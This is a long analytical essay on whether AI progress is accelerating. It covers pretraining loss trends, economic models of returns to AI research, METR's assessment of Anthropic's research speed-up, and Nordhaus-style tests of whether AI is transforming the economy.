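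In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so companies should track loss and use it in shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

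Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

A break of this kind has less dramatic explanations. In gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, the steep stretch partly reflects delayed research being applied together, and the loss should soon fall more slowly. From GPT-4's release in 2023 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by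 an average of roughly 0.04 a year, faster than the earlier rate but far slower than the recent one.

The measurements may also be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though its author doubts this. OpenAI used only a small amount of unseen code. It also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a model that uses them can have a higher loss per token without being any worse. This could make the slow period look slower than it was. But Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also decline over time.

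Loss reflects little of what happens to a model after pretraining. It hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while time horizons grew quickly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among downloadable models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did for the best downloadable models overall.

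This history fits Kurzweil's account of successive methods, though it covers only a few years. Reinforcement learning drove much of the progress while OpenAI's pretraining barely improved, and then pretraining began to improve again.

Other measures suggest that progress sped up but did not keep accelerating. Epoch AI links the acceleration in three of its four measures to the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of progress on the ECI each doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, with roughly steady growth before and after. These doublings alone don't show how much of the later increase came from AI's help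 with research.

The ECI and METR's other index, the MCI, don't show the sharp break that appears in OpenAI's loss in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use the chance to write more before answering. Whether progress in AI looks exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Steady growth on the ECI is a straight line, while the time horizons of many of the same models grow exponentially.

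The loss must level off eventually, because no model can predict every token of a text with certainty. OpenAI's record doesn't show how close that point is. Progress could continue even after the loss levels off, since models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do.

### The rising cost of each step

A trend can also end because people stop paying for it. Raschka would like to see the losses of OpenAI's models plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent fall in loss came from better methods and how much from more compute. The difference matters because improvements from scale alone become very expensive. If every tenfold increase in compute closed 10% of the remaining gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss, halving that gap would take nearly four million times as much compute.

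Doing more reinforcement learning was a cheap way to improve models when companies spent little on it. If it uses 1% of a training budget, a company can do ten times as much by raising the total budget by 9%. Once it uses half, doing ten times as much requires a total budget five and a half times as large. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this kind of reason, as reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

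Longer tasks may also cost more to run. Ord argues that the costs of AI are rising exponentially, and that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as a person. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view of recent gains. One reader of that post suggested testing whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the time horizon does.

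For example, suppose an AI completes a one-hour task for $5. After five doublings of its horizon, it can complete a 32-hour task. If the cost of the longest task also doubled each time, the 32-hour task would cost $160, which is still $5 for each hour of human work it replaces. If the cost tripled each time, the task would cost $1,215, or about $38 an hour. After another five doublings at that rate, the cost would be about $290 an hour, more than most employees cost.

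Falling prices could make up for this. If the price of a given ability fell by 90% a year, AI that cost ten times as much as a person would cost the same as a person within a year. But if costs rose faster than prices fell, METR's horizon could keep doubling for some time after the tasks companies could afford to automate had stopped getting longer.

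## Whether AI that improves AI speeds itself up

AI progress could keep its recent pace for years without an intelligence explosion. Good's prediction also requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner. Sceptics such as Naam doubt that AI's help with research is growing fast enough for that.

### When a feedback loop speeds up

In the model that Chan and colleagues use, the growth rate of software quality, A, depends on research effort, E, and on A itself:

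growth rate of A ∝ E^λ × A^(−β)

Better software slows further improvement, because researchers have already made the easier improvements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that researchers can make only once: removing duplicate text from web training data, and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

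Better software doesn't add human researchers, but once AI does all the research, research effort rises with the level of software, A. Growth then speeds up only if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

Suppose β is 1 and λ is 1.2. Each time the software doubles in quality, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, while the greater difficulty of further improvements divides it by 2. Growth is then about 15% faster, and the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. If λ is 0.8, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.74, which doesn't offset the division by 2, so the next doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last.

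Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If its supply is fixed and labour counts for half of research effort, doubling the labour multiplies total effort by only about 1.41, the square root of 2. A λ of 1.2 then works like a λ of 0.6, and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. The differences add up quickly:

| r (with β = 1) | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
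|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 1.32 | 23 years |

Even when r is 0.6, the software still goes through ten doublings, which make it about a thousand times as good. AI therefore keeps improving when r is low, but handing the research over to AI doesn't start a runaway. A measurement could confuse an r of 0.8 with one of 1.2, but the ten doublings take ten years at 0.8 and less than three at 1.2.

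Halving λ assumes that labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider two cases. If labour can easily replace computing power, perhaps because AI researchers can design smaller experiments that are just as informative, an explosion is possible whenever r is above 1. If it can hardly do so at all, computing power limits research effort however many researchers there are, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

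Tasks that only people can do create a similar limit. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the number of such tasks shrinks as AI improves. If it shrinks slowly, the remaining human work holds back research even when computing power is plentiful.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists have found diminishing returns to research in many industries. In the best-known study, published in 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping Moore's law going takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971, according to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*.

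An 18-fold increase in research effort is compatible with a high r, even though it looks like strong evidence against an explosion. It amounts to only about four doublings, and over the same period of roughly forty years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. When growth is steady, r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort, so r for chips was about 5. Chips still didn't improve explosively, because an explosion requires both a high r and a technology that can do its own research, and better chips did not supply more chip designers.

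For the economy as a whole, r seems to be much lower. If technology improves by 1.5% a year, it doubles in about 46 years. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double about three and a half times over those 46 years, which gives an r of roughly 0.3. Ideas are getting harder to find in both the chip industry and the wider economy, so we can't tell whether r is above or below 1 in AI just from the fact that ideas are getting harder to find there too.

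The same problem affects a more recent argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises their analysis, published in November. They found that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress costs more than the one before. They used an economic model to conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. However, the growth model predicts a rising cost per unit for any β above zero, including values low enough for an explosion. Their evidence is stronger against the idea that companies can cause an explosion just by hiring more people and building more data centres.

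### Estimates of r for AI

Nobody can observe r for fully automated AI research because people still direct the work, so economists estimate it from years when people did nearly all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) divides the growth rate of AI software by the growth rate of research effort. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, had described its main findings in a METR research note in July.

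The calculation assumes, based on earlier studies, that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. Over a similar period, the number of staff at leading companies and the computing power available for experiments each roughly tripled every year. If quality triples when effort triples, r is 1, which is the border between speeding up and slowing down.

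Other reasonable inputs give very different values of r. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly software progress that range from 1.5-fold, for the pretraining of small models, to tenfold, for all software improvements combined. If effort tripled every year, the lower estimate would imply an r of about 0.4 and the higher one about 2.1. The disagreement about r is therefore partly over which improvements to count.

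Research effort is also hard to measure. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how large that share is. If the share is already large, research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, and r is below 1 unless software progress has sped up to match. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out of their calculation, partly because their figure for software progress dates from 2024.

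The central estimates that Chan and colleagues used could also fall below 1 if the supply of computing power is fixed. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power by studying how companies' use of each varied with its price, but their results were inconclusive.

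Some software improvements may also help only very large models. If most are like that, AI researchers with a fixed supply of computing power could keep finding better methods without benefiting from them. But Cunningham and colleagues note that companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger ones. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more of it, though nobody knows how many they would find.

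### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the present loop, in which AI does only part of the research, already sustains itself. They multiply the returns to research, the gain in capability from better software, and the gain in research effort from a more capable model. If the product is above 1, progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power.

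The first number is r, which they put at 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where each doubling of computing power or software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Given those values, the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

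To estimate the real gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, well below the 15% threshold. To reach that threshold, AI would have had to make research about nine times as productive over the same period.

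The fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, it would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in one, which the author thinks very unlikely. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, finding its sample, questions and framing inadequate for judging the level of risk. Even an engineer who works four times as fast doesn't make research four times as productive if experiments take as long as before.

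In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. That is about 2% to 4% a point over 16 points, which would make the loop roughly three to seven times too weak. Naam, who draws on the same model, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. If the other numbers stay the same, that estimate means 16 points of progress made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Naam can therefore reach a much more sceptical conclusion than Cunningham and colleagues just by using a lower estimate of how much AI currently helps researchers, without assuming an unusually low r.

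How much AI helps researchers can change quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to bring a larger gain than the last, as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Naam's estimate for the loop in 2026 doesn't rule that out, because the loop would be stronger after that automation.

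The loop could also strengthen for a time and then weaken. Suppose two procedures each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that procedure a hundred times cheaper cuts the total cost by almost half, but further reductions save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with designing new kinds of model. Because of this unevenness, AI progress could speed up only in mathematics, programming and similar subjects, while other abilities improve at an ordinary pace.

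### What METR found at Anthropic

Naam and Cunningham et al. wrote before METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the assessment mattered because the public had depended mainly on AI companies for information about the technology and its risks.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer that Anthropic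 made during talks with the company. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. A straight line on such an index means exponential growth in the software and computing power behind a model, so a steeper line means faster exponential growth. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

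The confidence interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the figures may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for Anthropic's models, and they consist of well-specified tasks.

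The result depends considerably on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz observes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. The scores of internal models make that argument hard to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew the graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well. On that reading, part of the year's extra progress came from a one-off improvement.

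METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers at Anthropic had seen "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

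The size of the acceleration surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a 2025 forecasting study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, a measure of AI progress, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and trained forecasters gave 8%. METR did not find a tripling at Anthropic, but its estimate is much closer to a threefold speed-up than Greenblatt's was.

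Readers can check only a small part of the case. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could reveal only that it had done so and how far the findings depended on what was missing. The evidence METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. An outsider would need this kind of information to estimate r. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

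### Anthropic's threshold

METR's estimate is close to a threshold that Anthropic set in advance. Anthropic's safety policy, adopted in July 2026, defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" by two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or expected to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the speedup is due to AI's part in the research and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

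*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a less cautious private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

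The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, and it mattered only because the threshold is exactly 2. Crossing the threshold would show that AI had become very useful in AI research, but not that the process could sustain itself, because the definition doesn't depend on r.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra thinks that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made human researchers much more than twice as fast.

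Part of the reason is that progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If each contributed half of the old pace, and computing power kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If computing power contributed only a third, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

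Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two contribute equally and AI does not increase the computing power available for experiments, research effort rises only with the square root of labour. AI would then have to speed up labour four to nine times to make methods improve two to three times as fast.

Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner. To maintain the new pace, a company must keep increasing its labour at a higher rate. Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so the help from AI has to keep growing. Cotra estimates that after several months, AI must be speeding up labour about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from the company's internal models.

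A tenfold speed-up in this sense means that each researcher does everything, including thinking, at ten times the normal speed. This is more than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people usually can't do in one hour what one person does in ten hours. They have to divide the work and wait for each other.

Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on labour's share of research effort. For methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, the initial speed-up has to be about sixfold if labour's share is half, fourfold if it is two-thirds, and almost sixteenfold if it is one-third. The staff reports are consistent with Cotra's estimate, but METR found this sort of evidence weak in May.

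If doubling the pace of progress takes ten times as much labour, labour has a fairly weak effect on progress. Cotra's figure is so high because of the same assumption about experiments that lowered λ from 1.2 to 0.6. An explosion could still follow if each new model sped up researchers enough to overcome this weak effect, and Cotra notes that naively extrapolating the compounding gives superintelligence within a year. But a large speed-up of researchers today is not by itself a reason to expect strong returns from the next speed-up.

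### How much research AI does

Smith reports that sceptics have used data from OpenAI on what AI agents accomplish to argue that AI can automate only short stretches of AI research, and that it doesn't yet fully automate even the smaller tasks.

If the sceptics are right, a tenfold speed-up is hard to explain. If a researcher hands every task to an agent, and the agent finishes half of the work instantly but leaves the rest to be done at the old speed, the researcher works only twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to save 90% of the researcher's time, including time now spent giving instructions and checking results.

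The comparison isn't conclusive. An agent that fails to finish a task alone may still do most of it. Agents can also test many ideas at once that no researcher would have had time to try. OpenAI and Anthropic use different models, so evidence from one company may not apply to the other.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, has extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on AI research. In his projection, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the ones Claude has already taken on.

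Counts of code are even less direct. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were contributing about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. In another of METR's notes, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code still implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. When code takes much less effort to produce, engineers choose to write more of it, including code that wasn't worth writing before, so productivity rises by less than the amount of code.

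AI has also improved at parts of research other than writing code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared AI and human researchers' decisions about how to proceed with their work. Claude models from 2025 did better than the people half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. This is evidence against the view that AI can only carry out people's ideas, though choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing a project worth doing.

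### What a faster pace implies about r

The evidence from Anthropic makes it hard to deny that AI significantly helps AI research. It is much less informative about r, because progress can speed up for a time whether r is above or below 1.

Suppose β is 1 and λ is 0.8, so that r is too low for an explosion. A new model triples the company's research effort, which then stays constant. Progress immediately becomes about 2.4 times as fast. It then slows as the remaining improvements get harder, and returns to its old rate once the software is about 2.4 times as good. Someone who measured progress soon after the new model arrived would see a larger acceleration than the one METR found.

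Companies are also still handing tasks over to AI. Each newly automated task adds research effort, so progress can keep accelerating until few tasks are left to automate. Only then would further acceleration depend on r. But while people still do some essential tasks, they limit the effect of everything AI does, so even an r of 1.5 might not cause much acceleration yet. Naam was wrong to see no sign of acceleration in September, at least at Anthropic, but he could still be right that the loop can't sustain itself.

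If r is well above 1 and AI does nearly all the research, each doubling of software quality should take less time than the last, even if the company adds no computing power or staff. If r is below 1, the doublings should start to take longer soon after the company automates the last important tasks. A single change of pace, such as the one METR measured between two periods, can't distinguish these cases, but a longer record would help. Growth in computing power also makes the comparison difficult. The world's supply of AI chips grows by about 3.3 times a year, and companies have no commercial reason to stop buying them.

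Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish before full automation. The most useful would be the yearly rate of algorithmic progress inside each company, how the company divides its research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. The first two would let outsiders calculate r by Cunningham and colleagues' method, using current figures instead of estimates from 2024.

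They also suggest a simple way to find out how much computing power limits research. Companies could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers achieved almost as much as doubling both, a shortage of computing power would be unlikely to prevent an explosion. Managers might guess wrong, but they have seen many projects succeed, and others fail for lack of researchers or computing power. A randomised trial could measure the link between capability and research effort by giving some teams a newer model than others and comparing what they achieve.

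Some of these data already exist. Bot Mutiny notes that the redacted evidence included Anthropic's estimates of its algorithmic progress, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full assessment. Publishing the data might not settle the value of r, but it would let economists outside the company try to estimate it.

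## Whether capable AI transforms the economy

Even if AI improves itself faster and faster, life outside the companies that build it might change slowly. Economists can separately examine the assumption that capable AI changes the world, using statistics that governments have collected for decades.

### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), by the Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus, is the clearest attempt to turn the prediction into tests. Nordhaus dates the singularity to when the economy starts growing by more than 20% a year, fast enough to double in less than four years.

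Better computers alone do not transform the economy, because production also needs workers, energy and materials. For Nordhaus, the main question is how easily firms can substitute computing for these other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of computing falls by 10% relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1, firms use about 10% more computing per worker, and computing's share of their costs stays the same. If it is above 1, computing per worker rises by more than that, and the share grows. If it is below 1, computing per worker rises by less, the share shrinks, and further improvements in computing eventually have little effect.

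In Nordhaus's model, all capital is information capital, such as computers and software, and output grows as follows:

growth of output = α × (improvement in capital + growth in its quantity) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Suppose the workforce stays the same size while capital improves by 10% a year and its quantity grows by 3%. Output then grows by 5.2% a year if capital's share of income is 40%, and by 10.4% if it is 80%. Faster growth also allows more investment in capital, which speeds up growth again. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

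Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to US data ending around 2015, before today's language models existed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats three of them with newer data and adds other indicators.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped, because reliable, timely estimates are hard to make |
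| Productivity growth is speeding up | Failed | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Passed: singularity in about 100 years | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | Failed: the ratio fell slowly | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Passed: singularity in more than 100 years | Strong evidence for software and research, mild for equipment |
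| Official statistics are hiding rapid productivity growth | Failed | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Capital's share of income stood at roughly 40% and had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace, it would reach about 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and growth in the simulation would then pass 20% a year. The date is very rough. Nordhaus extended a straight line, although growth in the model speeds up as capital's share rises, so 2100 could be too late. He also did not know why the share had risen. Some economists suspect that housing or measurement errors explain much of the increase, in which case the trend has little to do with computers.

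The failure on productivity was clearer. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, was fastest in the 1950s and only about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, had argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus looked for it in other industries. If firms were buying much better technology than the statistics recorded, they would appear to get more output from the same inputs, so productivity outside information technology would rise quickly. Productivity across the economy had not risen quickly.

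He also checked whether consumers were spending a larger share of their money on goods that were rapidly getting cheaper. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, consumers tended to spend a slightly smaller share on these goods, which slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1% a year.

### The newer figures

On July 1, 2026, the Stanford economists rated two of their 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong indicators correspond to the two tests that Nordhaus's data had passed. Productivity growth had still not departed from recent levels.

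The economists call the evidence from an indicator "strong" if its latest figure is in the top 5% of the range they would expect if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. An indicator that was already rising before anyone used a language model can therefore get a strong rating just by continuing to rise, as capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets both have.

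A boom in data centre construction would raise three of the four mild indicators even if AI turned out to be useless. These are interest rates, electricity generation and the share of computers and similar machines in business equipment. Interest rates should rise if people expect to become much richer and so save less. But Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, explains that the boom also raises them by increasing demand in an economy already at full employment.

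Nordhaus expected a singularity to make capital grow faster than output, which would raise the ratio of capital to output. The Stanford economists, who dropped this test and others, think the ratio might rise at first but would eventually fall, because each unit of capital would produce ever more output. The slow fall that Nordhaus found is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

### What AI has done to the US economy

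Companies now spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, roughly 2.5% of US GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Harvard economist Furman estimated that this spending makes GDP only about 0.3% larger, or 0.6% with the stock market boom included. These figures describe a difference in the level of GDP, not extra growth every year.

By the third quarter of 2026, AI-related spending was above its earlier trend by about 1.3% of GDP, but most of that, about one percentage point, went to imported equipment. Imports don't add to a country's GDP, so counting spending alone can make AI's effect look much larger. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, for example, cites an earlier estimate by Furman that data centres and related capital accounted for about 90% of GDP growth in the first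 half of 2025.

Furman's newer estimate covers the effects of building data centres and of higher share prices, but leaves out any productivity gain from using AI. It is therefore useful for judging the investment boom, but much less useful for judging whether capable AI transforms an economy. Furman thinks AI use has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Other economists are more impressed. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noticed that output in information and communication industries rose while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was "making a large contribution to productivity growth" (Fortune, 2026). However, The Nightly reports that productivity across the whole economy grew by an estimated 1.9% in 2025, just below the long-run average and far below the rate during the internet boom.

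CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* explains why a gap between output and employment can mislead. Firms often keep more staff than they need during a downturn and cut hours afterwards, so output per hour rises without any new technology. Compared with 2013–2019, labour growth slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year through 2025, while output grew at nearly the same pace. But capital growth slowed too, which is odd if firms were replacing workers with machines.

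In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. They expect large and lasting gains later, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. In the Census Bureau's survey, about a quarter of US businesses used AI in late 2026, but more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

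Low use of AI explains part of its weak effect on productivity. It also means that no one has yet seen what happens to the US economy when firms everywhere rely on very capable AI.

### How fast people and organisations can change

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They contrast this view with two others. Those they call technological determinists think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Another group treats existing professions and rules as fixed and insists that technology fit around them.

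Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Determinists predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Others reply that AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. Even if AI cut the discovery time to zero, patients would still wait seven years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials cause a delay, but they think its length depends partly on what people decide to do about it. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and whether regulators could work differently.

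Narayanan gives an example from programming. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all code, software output would grow enormously and companies would build their own programs instead of buying them. AI has since come to write nearly all the code on many teams. These teams release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off. This is good evidence for Narayanan's view because programming is one of the things AI does best. However, a year is a short time, and people on those teams still decided what to build and checked the results.

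The argument is strongest for delays that do not depend on people's habits. A patient's body takes time to respond to a drug, however intelligent the drug's designer. The argument is weaker for delays caused by firms that are slow to reorganise, because a new competitor could build its whole business around AI from the start. If AI could also manage that competitor, how quickly people learn new ways of working would matter less.

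### The proponents' reply

Proponents reply that figures from before full automation cannot show what happens after it. As long as every process needs some human work, the supply of people restricts growth. Nordhaus, who doubts that a singularity is near, illustrates the point with aircraft. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes any limit on it.

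Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economic models without that restriction. In these models, if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically and workers' share of income would fall, even if the machines could not improve themselves. Philip Trammell also works on the Stanford tracker, and writes in an earlier edition of *Tracking the economic singularity* that there is "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in economic data. The two positions are compatible because the models describe an economy that does not exist yet.

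Some proponents also expected the weak effects seen so far. Patel has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. A forecaster who thinks later models will gain these abilities has no reason to expect large productivity gains in 2026.

The reply is reasonable, but if only complete automation counts, a proponent can explain away every year of ordinary growth by pointing to some task that people still do. To make the assumption testable, proponents have to say how much growth they expect at each stage of automation.

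*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) makes predictions for the years up to 2030 that are specific enough to be proved wrong. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company with an interest in the subject. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The economy then grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. At the pace Nordhaus used for his forecast, capital's share of income would take about 32 years to rise by the same 15 percentage points.

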